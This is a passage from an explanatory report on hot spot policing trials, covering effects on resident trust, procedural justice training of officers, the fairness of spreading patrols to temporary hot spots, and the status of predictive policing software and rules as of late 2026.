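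The count also does not measure how residents felt about the patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues say that cities need studies of police-community relations before deciding whether to adopt such a programme. The trial's design would have made effects on those relations hard to measure, because no cell was a treatment hot spot two weeks in a row. A permanent programme could send officers to the same chronic hot spot every day for years.

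Braga and colleagues summarise a trial in St. Louis County, Missouri, that surveyed residents of hot spots. Calls to police fell by 5 per cent where officers made extra patrols, but in the short term residents there trusted the police less than residents of the control areas did, and rated police treatment of them as less fair. Problem-oriented policing reduced calls by 7 per cent without a significant short-term loss of trust. In the longer term, residents in both kinds of treated area were more willing to cooperate with police. The early loss of trust may therefore have been temporary, but a force that measured only crime would have missed it.

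### Training officers in fair treatment

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training could improve how officers treat people in hot spots. Procedural justice means that officers let people give their side, treat them neutrally and with respect, and show trustworthy motives. The trial took place at 120 residential hot spots in Tucson, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; and Houston, Texas.

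The researchers matched 28 officers in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair for a 40-hour course, while the other had half a day of training in hot spot policing. The researchers also randomly divided the hot spots between the two groups, which patrolled them for nine months. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts.

The trained officers were more likely to listen and to treat people respectfully, and they made over 60 per cent fewer arrests. Residents' opinions changed less. On a four-point scale, belief that police harassed people on the street fell by 0.06 points where trained officers patrolled and rose by 0.08 elsewhere. The gap in belief that police used too much force was similar, but it would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test. Residents' ratings of police fairness and legitimacy did not differ significantly between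 the groups.

Recorded crime was 14 per cent lower in the hot spots with trained officers, a statistically significant difference. Part of that difference could be due to officers making fewer arrests, since an arrest often creates a crime report. Calls from the public, which avoid this problem, were 9 per cent lower, but that difference was not significant. Cambridge had few arrests but a larger than average drop in recorded crime, so arrests are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

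With only 14 officers in each group, a few unusually aggressive or patient individuals could have affected the results. Covid also disrupted the trial in Houston, where the final survey reached only 109 people. The results give no reason to think that respectful policing increases crime, which was a common worry. They do not show whether residents are better off with patrols than without them, because every hot spot had patrols.

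### Is it fairer to spread patrols out?

Fitzpatrick and colleagues treat protection from crime as a public service that a city should distribute by need, giving similar attention to places with similar needs and more to places with greater needs. A programme based only on chronic hot spots would neglect people on a residential street where a dispute has just turned violent. It would also keep officers in the same few neighbourhoods all year, so the same residents would bear the burden of being watched. Patrolling temporary hot spots as well spreads both the protection and the burden. In Pittsburgh, temporary hot spots covered five times as much of the city over the year as chronic ones.

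The obvious objection to patrolling temporary hot spots is that it brings more neighbourhoods under police attention. A temporary hot spot in Pittsburgh had about 12 patrols in its week on the map. In the control group, where researchers withheld the forecasts from police, a temporary hot spot had a serious violent crime only about once in 62 weeks, so nearly everyone the officers met would have had no part in any violence. The patrols may do little harm if officers are polite and soon leave, but if they stop and search people, the programme brings those stops to streets that previously had few.

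In the trial, chronic and temporary hot spots got about the same patrol time, but violence was more than five times as common at the chronic ones. Relative to the number of violent crimes in the control group, temporary hot spots got nearly five times as many patrols. A city that distributed patrols strictly by need would send more of them to chronic hot spots. The best argument for the even split is that an extra patrol may add little at a chronic hot spot, but the trial's counts are too small to confirm that.

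The fairness of the wider spread also depends on who lives on the streets the map adds. The reported fall in non-white victims in Pittsburgh, if real, would be a strong point in the programme's favour, but a full assessment would weigh it against the number of police stops in each racial group. A police force could publish both figures alongside its crime results.

### Forecasting in late 2026

PredPol and HunchLab, the two best-known American products, no longer exist under their original names. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. The company behind it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. ShotSpotter, HunchLab's owner, became SoundThinking and took over parts of PredPol's business. It has sold HunchLab's successor as ResourceRouter, which uses forecasts to direct patrols.

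Santa Cruz, the Californian city where PredPol began, barred its police in 2020 from using predictive policing without the city council's approval, and Oakland banned it in 2021. The European Union's AI Act does not ban place-based forecasts, but police who use them must still obey data protection law and laws against discrimination.

Britain is still investing in forecasting where crime will happen. *Policing and AI*, a page from the British research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists predicting crime hot spots among the uses of AI that UK police are already trying. In August 2025 the government announced plans for an interactive map that would forecast crime, including knife crime, across England and Wales by 2030.

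Banning the software would not remove the bias in the data. Police who go back to simple crime maps still rely on what residents report and what patrols find. In the Bogotá simulation, a moving average misplaced hot spots about as badly as the more complex model.
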